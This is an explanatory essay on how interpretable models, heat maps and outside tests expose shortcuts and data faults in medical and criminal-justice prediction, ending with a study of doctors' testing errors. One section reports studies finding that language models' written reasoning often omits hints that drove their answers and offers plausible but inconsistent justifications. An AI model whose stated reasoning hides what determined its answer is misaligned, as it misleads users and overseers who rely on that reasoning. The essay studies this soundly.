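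In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated from the same pneumonia records that a history of asthma cut the odds of death by 20 percent. By that estimate, an asthma patient whose risk would otherwise be 10 percent would have a risk of about 8 percent.

| Asthma term | Odds of death | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
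| As learned (odds cut by 20 percent) | 0.8 : 9 | 8.2% |
| Deleted | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Redrawn to raise the odds by half | 1.5 : 9 | 14.3% |

If a hospital sends home everyone below 9 percent, deleting the term changes the recommendation for this patient from home to hospital.

None of these figures is the patient's risk without treatment. The 8.2 percent describes asthma patients who received hospital care. The 10 percent is the prediction when the model ignores asthma, and it is not based on observations of untreated asthma patients. The 14.3 percent depends on a number I chose for illustration, just as any redrawn curve would depend on an expert's guess.

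The problem goes beyond asthma. Every patient in the database was a hospital inpatient, so the records cannot show what happens to people treated at home. Researchers would need data on home treatment, but they usually cannot withhold care from sick people to collect it.

An accuracy test on past patients cannot show whether an edit was right either. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model scores better if it treats asthma as protective. Caruana points out in a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that this kind of test rewards a model for such patterns. A hospital that compared the original and edited models by AUC alone could well choose the dangerous one. However, the original model would be the right choice for a health insurer that wants to forecast deaths under normal care.

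Caruana recommends keeping suspect features such as asthma in the training data and editing their terms afterwards, rather than removing them before training. This is probably because features overlap. Wheezing is also among the 46 features, and a model trained without asthma could attach part of the pattern to wheezing, where a reviewer would be less likely to recognise it.

Overlap between features also makes the model harder to edit than it looks. Another of the 46 features is the number of diseases a patient has, which includes asthma according to the 1997 list of features. After an expert deletes the asthma term, a patient's asthma can still change the prediction through the disease-count term.

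### Faults in the way hospitals recorded data

The curves revealed faults that affected thousands of records at once, unlike the usual data error, which is one wrong value in one patient's record.

In the pneumonia data, 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. The model's curve showed high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates but no differences in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When Caruana and colleagues looked into this, they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

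If a hospital using the model enters a patient's true heart rate of 80, the prediction is based on a part of the curve that no data supports. Most patients have a heart rate in that range. The hospital's software would have to enter zero to get the prediction the developers intended.

Blood urea nitrogen, a blood test related to kidney function, had the same coding. Most patients had a zero, and the curve gave them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the model was partly using doctors' impressions, and its predictions could go wrong if a hospital started testing everyone. But zero also covered normal results, which would lower the risk for an ordinary medical reason, and the curve is consistent with both explanations.

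Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, had described the coding in 1997 in a note to their list of features. Yet in 2015 Caruana and his co-authors still called the heart-rate finding surprising. Someone checked the documentation only after seeing an odd-looking curve.

The readmission data treated babies born in the hospital as patients leaving it for the first time, so any return within 30 days counted as a readmission. Caruana and colleagues' enlarged plot of the age curve from birth to age two shows negative values for the first two months and positive values from 3 to 15 months. The values were tiny, −0.04 at the lowest, and counting newborns this way isn't necessarily a mistake, but a hospital should know about it before using the model to plan care for adults.

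### The marks left by treatment thresholds

Some curves jump at particular values. For instance, the pneumonia risk rises slightly at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement had changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to seek care. A jump at a round number may reflect treatment decisions, because doctors often start a treatment at a round number and the body does not usually change abruptly there.

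An invented example shows how this can distort a curve. Suppose that the untreated risk of death rises steadily from 10 percent at a blood value of 2 to 20 percent at 4, and that a treatment holds the risk at 12 percent. If doctors always start the treatment at 4, the recorded risk climbs to almost 20 percent and then drops to 12. Patients with values between 2.4 and 4 would have done better with the treatment. If some doctors start at 3 and others at 5, the curve has a rounded peak instead of a sudden drop.

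Lengerich and colleagues designed one statistical test for jumps and another for peaks. To test for a jump, they replace the fitted curve around a given value with a straight line and calculate how much less probable the patients' actual outcomes become. A large drop in probability suggests that the jump is real. To test for a peak, they look for a point where the curve stops rising and starts to fall. They ignore valleys, because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a measurement. They also refit the model on resampled data to estimate how certain each result is.

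They applied the method to the old pneumonia data and to three successive versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Two of the findings concern blood sodium and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

| | Creatinine (newest version of MIMIC) | Sodium (all three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pattern | Risk rises with the level | Risk rises above the healthy range of 135 to 145 |
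| Observed pattern | Risk is highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Risk falls from 150 mEq/L, and is lower above 155 than at 145 |
| Recorded treatment | Continuous dialysis increases sharply at 3 and at 6 | Water and electrolyte replacement increases at about 150 |

The treatment records make this stronger evidence than the asthma example, where the explanation came from doctors' judgement. The records fit the sodium pattern better than the creatinine pattern, because dialysis first increases at creatinine levels where risk is near its highest, not where it falls. Another possible explanation is that people who have lived with kidney failure for years may have very high creatinine but be less acutely ill than people whose kidneys have just failed.

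Whatever the cause, a model trained on such data could give a patient with dangerously high sodium a lower risk score than one with a mild excess, and a hospital that assigned care by score might neglect the sicker patient. Lengerich and colleagues also suggest that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from treatment that now goes mainly to the worst cases. This is a hypothesis, and they say that prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, will be needed to establish cause and effect.

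### Whether doctors can read the curves

So far, the people reading the curves were mostly the researchers who built the models. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested 12 doctors at a German university hospital. The doctors watched a ten-minute video, then worked through eight curves and surfaces from a model that predicts death in intensive care. Half agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

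The doctors read individual values correctly 91 percent of the time. They also correctly judged 83 percent of yes-or-no statements about the curves, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. Guessing would give 50 percent. They typically felt "certain" that they had understood. They had the most trouble with zigzagging curves, surfaces with weak signals, and strange values at the extremes.

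The doctors also had to decide whether each curve should stay in the model, and they agreed barely more often than chance would produce, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept most curves and planned to treat the output with caution, while others accepted only what matched their medical knowledge. With 12 participants the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the repaired model would depend heavily on who repaired it. The statements also told the doctors where to look, so the study does not show how many odd features they would have spotted unprompted.

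Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) later put such a review into practice in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They used 15,589 intensive-care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. They reduced 1,423 candidate features to 80, each with its own curve, and added five terms that each combined two features. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then inspected all 85 terms together, using four reasons for exclusion that they had agreed beforehand.

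The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per term. The team found problems in 33 terms and removed 18. The most common reason, which applied to ten of them, was that nobody could tell what the term meant. Six contained artefacts of data collection and six contradicted medical knowledge, and some terms fell into more than one group. The team found no term that reproduced unequal treatment of patients.

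The team's clearest discovery was that the hospital had changed how it measured a blood-clotting test in 2019, which the team recognised from a chart of how often each value occurred. Patterns from the earlier years would no longer hold, so the team removed all five clotting curves. Those patterns were a shortcut in the sense used earlier, and a black-box model trained on the same records could have relied on them without anyone noticing.

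It is less clear whether the review improved the predictions. The table gives two measures and how much each varied across repeated training runs. The precision-recall area is higher when a model finds more of the rare readmissions with fewer false alarms, and random guessing would score only about 0.06.

| Model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 single curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
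| 80 single curves and 5 pairs | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| 67 curves left after inspection | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |
| Black box (gradient boosting, 1,423 features) | 0.123 ± 0.016 | 0.665 ± 0.036 |

Hegselmann and colleagues say that inspection raised performance, and the inspected model did outperform the 85-term model. But the 80 single curves had performed at least as well before anyone inspected them, so the gain may have come from dropping the five pairs. It is safer to conclude that the team removed 18 terms with little or no measurable loss of performance.

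The team's notes describe two habits among its members that weaken this kind of review. They tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. They were also inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something useful when a curve was hard to interpret, although that is when a reviewer has the least reason for confidence.

Size also limits how thoroughly people can check a readable model. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and reviewing them all at three minutes each would take over 200 hours. They suggest sorting the terms by importance or showing only those that matter most for a given patient. This makes review manageable, but a rule that affects a small group of patients could rank low on the list.

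### When the expert's correction is wrong

Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as cause and effect. A curve accurately shows how the model uses a feature, but its shape can change if the developers add or remove other features.

A surprising pattern can also be real. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk. A reviewer who deleted every unexpected pattern might delete this one. Caruana and colleagues kept it and suggest that it reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

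Chest pain is a harder case. The 2015 model predicted a lower risk for patients with "history of chest pain". Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients were already known to be vulnerable and so received earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed removing or editing the term if further investigation confirmed this. But the 1997 list instead has "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. The other patient-history features match across the two lists, so these are very probably two names for the same item. An expert will associate "history of chest pain" with heart patients under regular care, but "pleuritic chest pain" with a symptom of the present illness.

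Lengerich and colleagues found that chest pain was associated with more than 30 percent lower odds of death, which would take a patient from a 10 percent risk to about 7 percent. If people with this pain are less ill, deleting the chest pain term from the model would put some of them in hospital unnecessarily. But if they survived because of better care, keeping the term would send home some who need to be in hospital. The curve looks the same in both cases, so only further evidence, such as when these patients arrived and what treatment they received, could show whether to keep the term.

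## Errors found in black-box models and in individual records

Doctors could question the asthma rule because the model had a term labelled "asthma". A chest X-ray model combines a grid of brightness values through millions of weights, none of which is labelled with a medical meaning. Researchers have still found shortcuts in these models, mostly by combining heat maps with tests on images from other hospitals.

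### How software produces a heat map or a feature score

One common kind of heat map uses the last stage of the network's own calculation.

1. The software shrinks the X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels.
2. The network's layers convert the image into a grid of 7 × 7 squares. Each square has a list of numbers, and each number measures how strongly a pattern that the network learned in training appears there.
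3. For a possible answer, such as "pneumonia", the software multiplies each number by the network's weight for that pattern and adds up the results. The score of the square in row *i* and column *j* is *Y*ᵢⱼ = Σ *B*ₖ*X*ₖᵢⱼ + *B*₀, where *X*ₖᵢⱼ is the strength of pattern *k*, *B*ₖ is its weight and *B*₀ is a baseline.
4. The software colours the squares by score and stretches the grid over the X-ray.

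Each square covers about 2 percent of the image. If a square contains two patterns with strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, and their weights are 2 and −1, its score is 1.6 plus the baseline. A bright square in the corner shows the doctor where the network found evidence, but she has to guess whether the evidence was a letter, a metal marker or the shade of the background.

Other methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colour the pixels with the largest effects. These maps are finer but often speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

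For a table of named features, SHAP adds the features in every possible order and scores each one by its average effect on the model's output. Suppose a model uses only oxygen and age. Its average output is a 10 percent risk, and its output for one patient is 24 percent. With only his oxygen level filled in, the output is 18 percent, and with only his age it is 12. Oxygen adds 8 points if it comes first and 12 if second, so its score is 10. Age adds 2 or 6, so its score is 4. The two scores add up to the 14-point difference between this patient's risk and the average.

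The software usually "leaves out" a feature by substituting values from other patients, which can create combinations that no real patient has. Even a correct score measures only how a feature affected the prediction. From a score of −2 for asthma, the doctor would learn that asthma lowered this man's predicted risk, but she would still have to work out that asthma shouldn't lower it.

### The hospital in the X-ray

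*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2 percent from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 percent from a hospital network in Indiana.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Because it did better on the combined images than on either hospital's alone, the network was probably using differences between the hospitals. In the combined images, roughly nine out of ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and eight out of ten images without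 pneumonia came from NIH, so a model could separate most of the patients with pneumonia from most of those without it just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps showed strong evidence of the hospital in the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have removed the shortcut, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 squares in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

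These heat maps came from the network that identified which hospital an X-ray came from. They showed that a network could detect the hospital from the image, but not that the pneumonia model used this information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent but changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals, from evenly to very unevenly. They then trained a new model on each set.

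| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model appeared to perform, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than the heat maps that the model used a shortcut, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

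Scanners can cause the same problem within one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients, so a pneumonia model could improve its predictions by detecting which department an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images.

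### Side markers and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) questioned the training data. The positive images came from one collection and the negative images from another, so even a trivial difference between the collections would predict the disease.

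They trained a network on similar data, with 408 positive images mainly from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH. When they tested it on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain, the network lost half of its predictive performance. A network trained on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative images came from the same region, also did badly on the other collection. These tests showed that there was a problem but didn't identify its cause.

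The heat maps suggested which features the networks might be relying on. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and vice versa. This made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed side markers.

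To test the markers' effect, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the marker typical of the positive collection and fell when it received the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top border of the image also raised the odds, probably because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

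Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that in both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both hospitals, a model that uses sex as a shortcut will pass the outside test. The team therefore thinks that only a minority of its models' performance came from real signs of disease, although it did not measure how much of the rest came from such shortcuts.

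### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

Published cases like these can't show how often inspection misses a fault, because teams that looked at their heat maps and saw nothing odd have no fault to report. If 100 teams had models with shortcuts and five noticed, the literature might contain five successes and no failures. The researchers in both cases also had reasons to look for differences between collections before they made a heat map.

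To measure how often people miss faults, researchers have to plant some and check whether people find them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand images, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They planted two other shortcuts, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

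To confirm that each model had learned its shortcut, the researchers added the tag, stripes or blur to images that the model had put in other classes. They called a model faulty if this moved more than 85 percent of those images into the class linked to the shortcut, and sound if it moved fewer than 10 percent.

When the team showed the faulty models images with the tag, the heat maps highlighted it, but the sound models' heat maps often did too. The table shows how closely the simplest pixel method's maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated images score close to 0.

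| Images with the tag | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For the dog images, the heat maps gave slightly more reason to suspect the model without the fault than the faulty one. This warning sign has a high false-alarm rate. A doctor who sees a bright hospital tag on a heat map can't conclude that the model depends on it. She would need a test like DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap to find out.

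A user who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert her. The maps did differ for most of the methods, with similarity between only 0.32 and 0.42. But she has only one model, and she can't tell that its maps are abnormal without a sound model for comparison. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and the heat maps did not reliably reveal it even when the team knew it was there.

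The team also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group received a warning about possible shortcuts. The study tested heat maps, concept scores, and a display of the training images that most influenced the output. Concept scores measure how much a concept named in advance, such as stripes, affects the output. The table gives the median ratings.

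| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who were not warned did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any of the displays, and that among those who were warned, only people who saw concept scores rejected it. This reading is fair but slightly harsh, because heat maps lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so they seem to have made people more doubtful of the faulty model. That doubt would be useful if it led to further tests. But a rating of 3 does not stop anyone from installing the model, and a task about dogs is weak evidence of how radiologists would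 do.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) criticises the way Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations. It argues that explanations often carry information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form that people usually can't see. If that is right, software might find faults in a set of heat maps that a doctor would miss in the same maps. This would help developers more than doctors.

Developers can also search the data for shortcuts without heat maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the data contain that shortcut. The networks detected both kinds in a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This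 approach can find only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to look for.

### One wrong answer on a form

A model can also give a bad result because somebody entered a wrong value for one person. In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a New York Times opinion piece by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, attributes the refusal to a high score from COMPAS. American courts and prisons widely use COMPAS, a commercial program from Northpointe (now equivant), to estimate the risk that someone will commit another crime.

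*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the inputs to his score, but only after the parole board had turned him down. He could check the answers on the form against the facts of his life, but he couldn't find out how the mistake had affected his score because the company treats the weights as a trade secret. As a result, he failed to persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same score and argued for parole in spite of it, and the board released him.

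A scorecard would have made the dispute easy to settle. Suppose Rodríguez's total was eight, three of those points came from the wrong answer, and seven or more counted as high risk. The corrected total would be five, which would put him in a lower group. If the wrong answer added no points, the board could ignore it. With COMPAS, neither he nor the board could tell whether the wrong answer had affected his score. The form has 137 items, and equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of them concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score, so the answer may not have counted.

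The case shows that seeing a model's inputs is different from seeing its calculation. A list of the features shows what the model leaves out. For example, COMPAS scores ignore the current charge, and Rudin and colleagues found a man charged with kidnapping, with no earlier crimes, who had the lowest possible risk score. A person who sees the values entered for him can find a mistake in them, but he needs to see the calculation to know how the mistake affects his score.

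Documentation was a poor substitute. The company had published an equation for its violence score:

score = (age × −*w*) + (age at first arrest × −*w*) + (history of violence × *w*) + (vocation and education × *w*) + (history of noncompliance × *w*).

The company did not publish the weights *w*, which can differ from term to term, or the way the answers combine into terms such as "history of violence". The equation may also be inaccurate. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest scores at each age in Broward County, Florida. These mostly belonged to people with no criminal history, so they should have fallen on a straight line if the equation were right, but they formed a curve. Critics later objected that the team had been wrong to take the equation as the exact calculation, according to the team's paper *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. A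 prisoner who tried to recompute his score from the company's documentation would have made the same mistake.

Wrong inputs are probably common on long forms. If each entry has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, about three-quarters of 137-item questionnaires would contain at least one error and about 40 percent would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they suggest that this error rate could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's questionnaire. A model with five inputs would have an error on only 5 percent of its forms, which is a good reason to prefer models with fewer inputs.

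People still have to check a simple, open calculation for errors. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian defendant whose long criminal history was mistyped as a much shorter one in a simple scoring system. He was released before trial and murdered a bystander. The mistake was easy to find, but nobody checked in time. It made his score too low, and defendants have no reason to complain about such errors. In Broward County, Rudin's team found several people with long or serious criminal histories and the lowest scores, but could not tell whether these were errors because the calculation was secret.

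### Replacing the black box

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that the remedy is to use readable models from the start. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which. Anyone who relies on it has to trust both the model and the explanation.

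Rudin's argument against black-box models is strong in criminal justice because they offer no gain in accuracy to justify the risk of undetected errors. She and her colleagues cite studies on several datasets in which models based on age and the number of past crimes predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did. A judge could memorise some of these simpler models and work out the score without a calculator.

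COMPAS is also a black box largely because its owner keeps it secret, and the owner or a court could change that. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that developers should not be able to withhold such evidence from criminal proceedings as a trade secret. In her newspaper article, she suggests disclosing it under a protective order, which would let a defendant's lawyers examine the calculation but forbid them to pass it on to competitors.

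Disclosure would do much less for an X-ray model. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 parameters, and a doctor would learn nothing from seeing them. The usual reply to Rudin is that for images and free text there is often no equally accurate readable model to switch to. A simple model can give each word in a medical note a weight, but "pneumonia" then counts the same in "severe pneumonia" as in "no sign of pneumonia".

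Simplifying only a model's last step doesn't solve this. DeGrave and colleagues also tried logistic regression, but its inputs were 1,024 unnamed features from a neural network trained on ordinary photographs. It handled images from elsewhere no better than the other models did.

In a partly transparent model, a network first estimates concepts that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and a simple formula then combines them into a grade. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on knee X-rays. The doctor can correct a concept that the network got wrong and see how the grade changes, but she can't see how the network recognised a bone spur, so the first step could still rely on a shortcut.

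Rudin's argument therefore holds best for data in tables of named features, which most risk scores in courts, child protection and hospital wards use. For images and text, it is a good reason to ask whether anyone has tried a readable model, but some hospitals will have to choose between a black box and no model at all.

### When the explanation is a paragraph

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this text describes what determined the answer by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

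*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint also tended to be longer, so a doctor can't take length as a sign that nothing was left out.

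A patient's file contains many hints that could influence a model's answer. Suppose a referral letter says "probably heart failure", and the model gives the same diagnosis, with the swollen ankles and the blood test as its stated reasons. If the letter determined the answer, the doctor may count the letter writer's opinion twice. A list of the model's inputs won't prevent this, because it shows that the model received the letter but not how much the letter affected the answer.

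How often this happens depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues used no planted hints. They asked models, for example, whether one place is further south than another, then asked again with the places reversed. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both questions, which can't be right, and justified each answer with plausible facts. This happened in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length, even though Claude usually failed to mention the hints in the other study. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and neither study involved real patients or professional users, so the percentages don't show how often a hospital's current system would make these errors.

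The facts in a rationale can still be useful. If a model cites a drug interaction that the doctor had overlooked, she can look it up, and the interaction is worth knowing about regardless of why the model mentioned it. But a sensible rationale doesn't show that the model ignored everything the rationale leaves out. If she suspects that the referral letter influenced the diagnosis, she can delete the sentence about heart failure and run the case again, preferably several times, because a language model's answers can vary by chance. If the diagnosis keeps changing when the sentence is removed, the sentence influenced it. Like the marker swap, this only tests for an influence that she has already thought of.

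## What decision-makers overlook, and whether explanations redirect their attention

The faults described so far were in models or their data, but selective perception is a fault in the decision-maker. People can seldom report it themselves because they are bad at explaining why they noticed one thing and missed another, so researchers look for it in past decisions. They train a model to predict the outcome that the decision should have depended on, such as a heart attack, using information available at the time. Then they look for decisions that don't fit the predicted risk. If an emergency department tests many patients with a 1 percent risk but sends many with a 20 percent risk home untested, its doctors may be overlooking something.

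Decision-makers may also have information that the model lacks, such as how a patient describes the pain. To find out whether the decision-maker or the model's prediction was right, a researcher needs to know what was wrong with the patient, which is unknown in many cases.

### When only some outcomes are known

A heart test gives results only for patients who are tested, and a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases him. This is called the selective-labels problem, because an earlier human decision determines which cases have a label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. The asthma rule came from a related problem. The hospital knew every patient's outcome, but its treatment had changed some of those outcomes.

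Suppose 100 patients have identical records. A doctor tests the 20 who look ill and finds a blocked artery in eight. A model trained on those tests will give everyone with this record a 40 percent risk, which implies another 32 blockages among the 80 patients she didn't test. If she chose well, there might be only two, but a researcher who trusted the model would conclude that she had missed 32.

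A model's predictions can be heavily biased when doctors see information it doesn't use. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied how emergency doctors at a leading American hospital decide whom to test for a heart attack. Among the patients kept back to check the model, 266 had a positive test, and the model's predictions, taken at face value, implied 2,738 more positives among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. Some patients also had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity that doctors see but the main model did not use. Adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for 97.5 percent of these patients, including all of the highest-risk untested patients, so the doctors had often been right to disagree with the model.

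Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore use the model only to pick out groups of patients, and then judge the doctors by what happened to each group. Doctors over-tested a group if their tests on it rarely led to treatment. They under-tested a group if many of its untested members soon suffered the kind of harm an untreated blockage causes. Neither check requires guessing a missing test result. A poor model might fail to find such groups, but the outcomes would still show whether the groups it did find received the wrong care.

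### Whom the doctors tested

The data covered 246,265 emergency visits between 2010 and 2015. The model used 16,405 items from each patient's record, including the main symptom and diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results from the previous two years. "Testing" meant either a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries. Doctors tested patients after 2.9 percent of visits, and about one test in seven led to treatment.

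The tests cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life gained, which is below a commonly used limit of $150,000. The figure was $46,017 for the fifth of tested patients with the highest predicted risk and $1,352,466 for the fifth with the lowest. At the $150,000 limit, 62 percent of tests were on patients whose predicted risk was too low to justify the cost.

Yet doctors tested only 38.3 percent of the patients in the highest-risk group. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked whether the others had been in danger by counting deaths and serious heart problems over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2 percent. The rate was 1.1 percent among all untested patients but 8.3 percent among those in the two highest-risk bands, who made up just under 1 percent of the untested. The true rates may be higher, since the hospital would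 not know about non-fatal events treated at other hospitals.

A doctor might knowingly leave a high-risk patient untested because the patient is too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients with recorded signs of this, but a doctor could have seen signs that were not recorded. So they looked at patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3 percent of these patients, whose doctors apparently did not suspect heart trouble, had a serious event within 30 days.

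They also used a natural experiment. Some shifts of emergency staff test more than others, and patients don't choose their shift. More testing had no significant effect on health overall. But among the highest-risk patients, those who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third, less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the shifts that tested least. This is the best evidence that leaving such patients untested was a mistake, although a team that tests more may also be more alert in other ways, which could help the sickest patients most.

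The number of patients the doctors missed is much less certain. Correcting the under-testing would increase the number of tests by between 15.6 and 99.5 percent, depending on the assumptions. Insurance records from 4.4 million Medicare visits, mostly by older Americans, also showed both kinds of error, but they contained no ECGs.

### The pull of chest pain

Payment for each test could explain why doctors test too much, but not why they also leave high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked for errors of judgement. They built a series of risk models, each with a different number of variables, and compared them with both the test results and the doctors' decisions. The model that best predicted the results used 224 variables, while the one that best matched the decisions used only 49. The extra information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage but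 had no detectable relation to whom the doctors tested.

The doctors weighted most of the 49 variables fairly well. Chest pain was the clearest exception. It raises the risk of a heart attack, but at the same predicted risk, doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test a patient who complained of it. More generally, they gave too much weight to symptoms and, to a lesser extent, demographic facts such as age, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs, which appear as long columns of numbers.

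A symptom's most important feature was how typical it was of a heart attack. To measure this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer divided each symptom's frequency among patients with a blockage by its frequency among those without one. If 40 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second had chest pain, for example, the ratio would be 5. A doctor should use that ratio once, when estimating the risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer theorize that doctors in effect apply it again to an estimate that already includes it, much like the doctor in the earlier example who counted a lactate result twice. The patients with the highest risk from typical symptoms were 16.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than their overall risk warranted. Moving an average patient to the 98th percentile of risk would have raised the chance of testing by the same amount.

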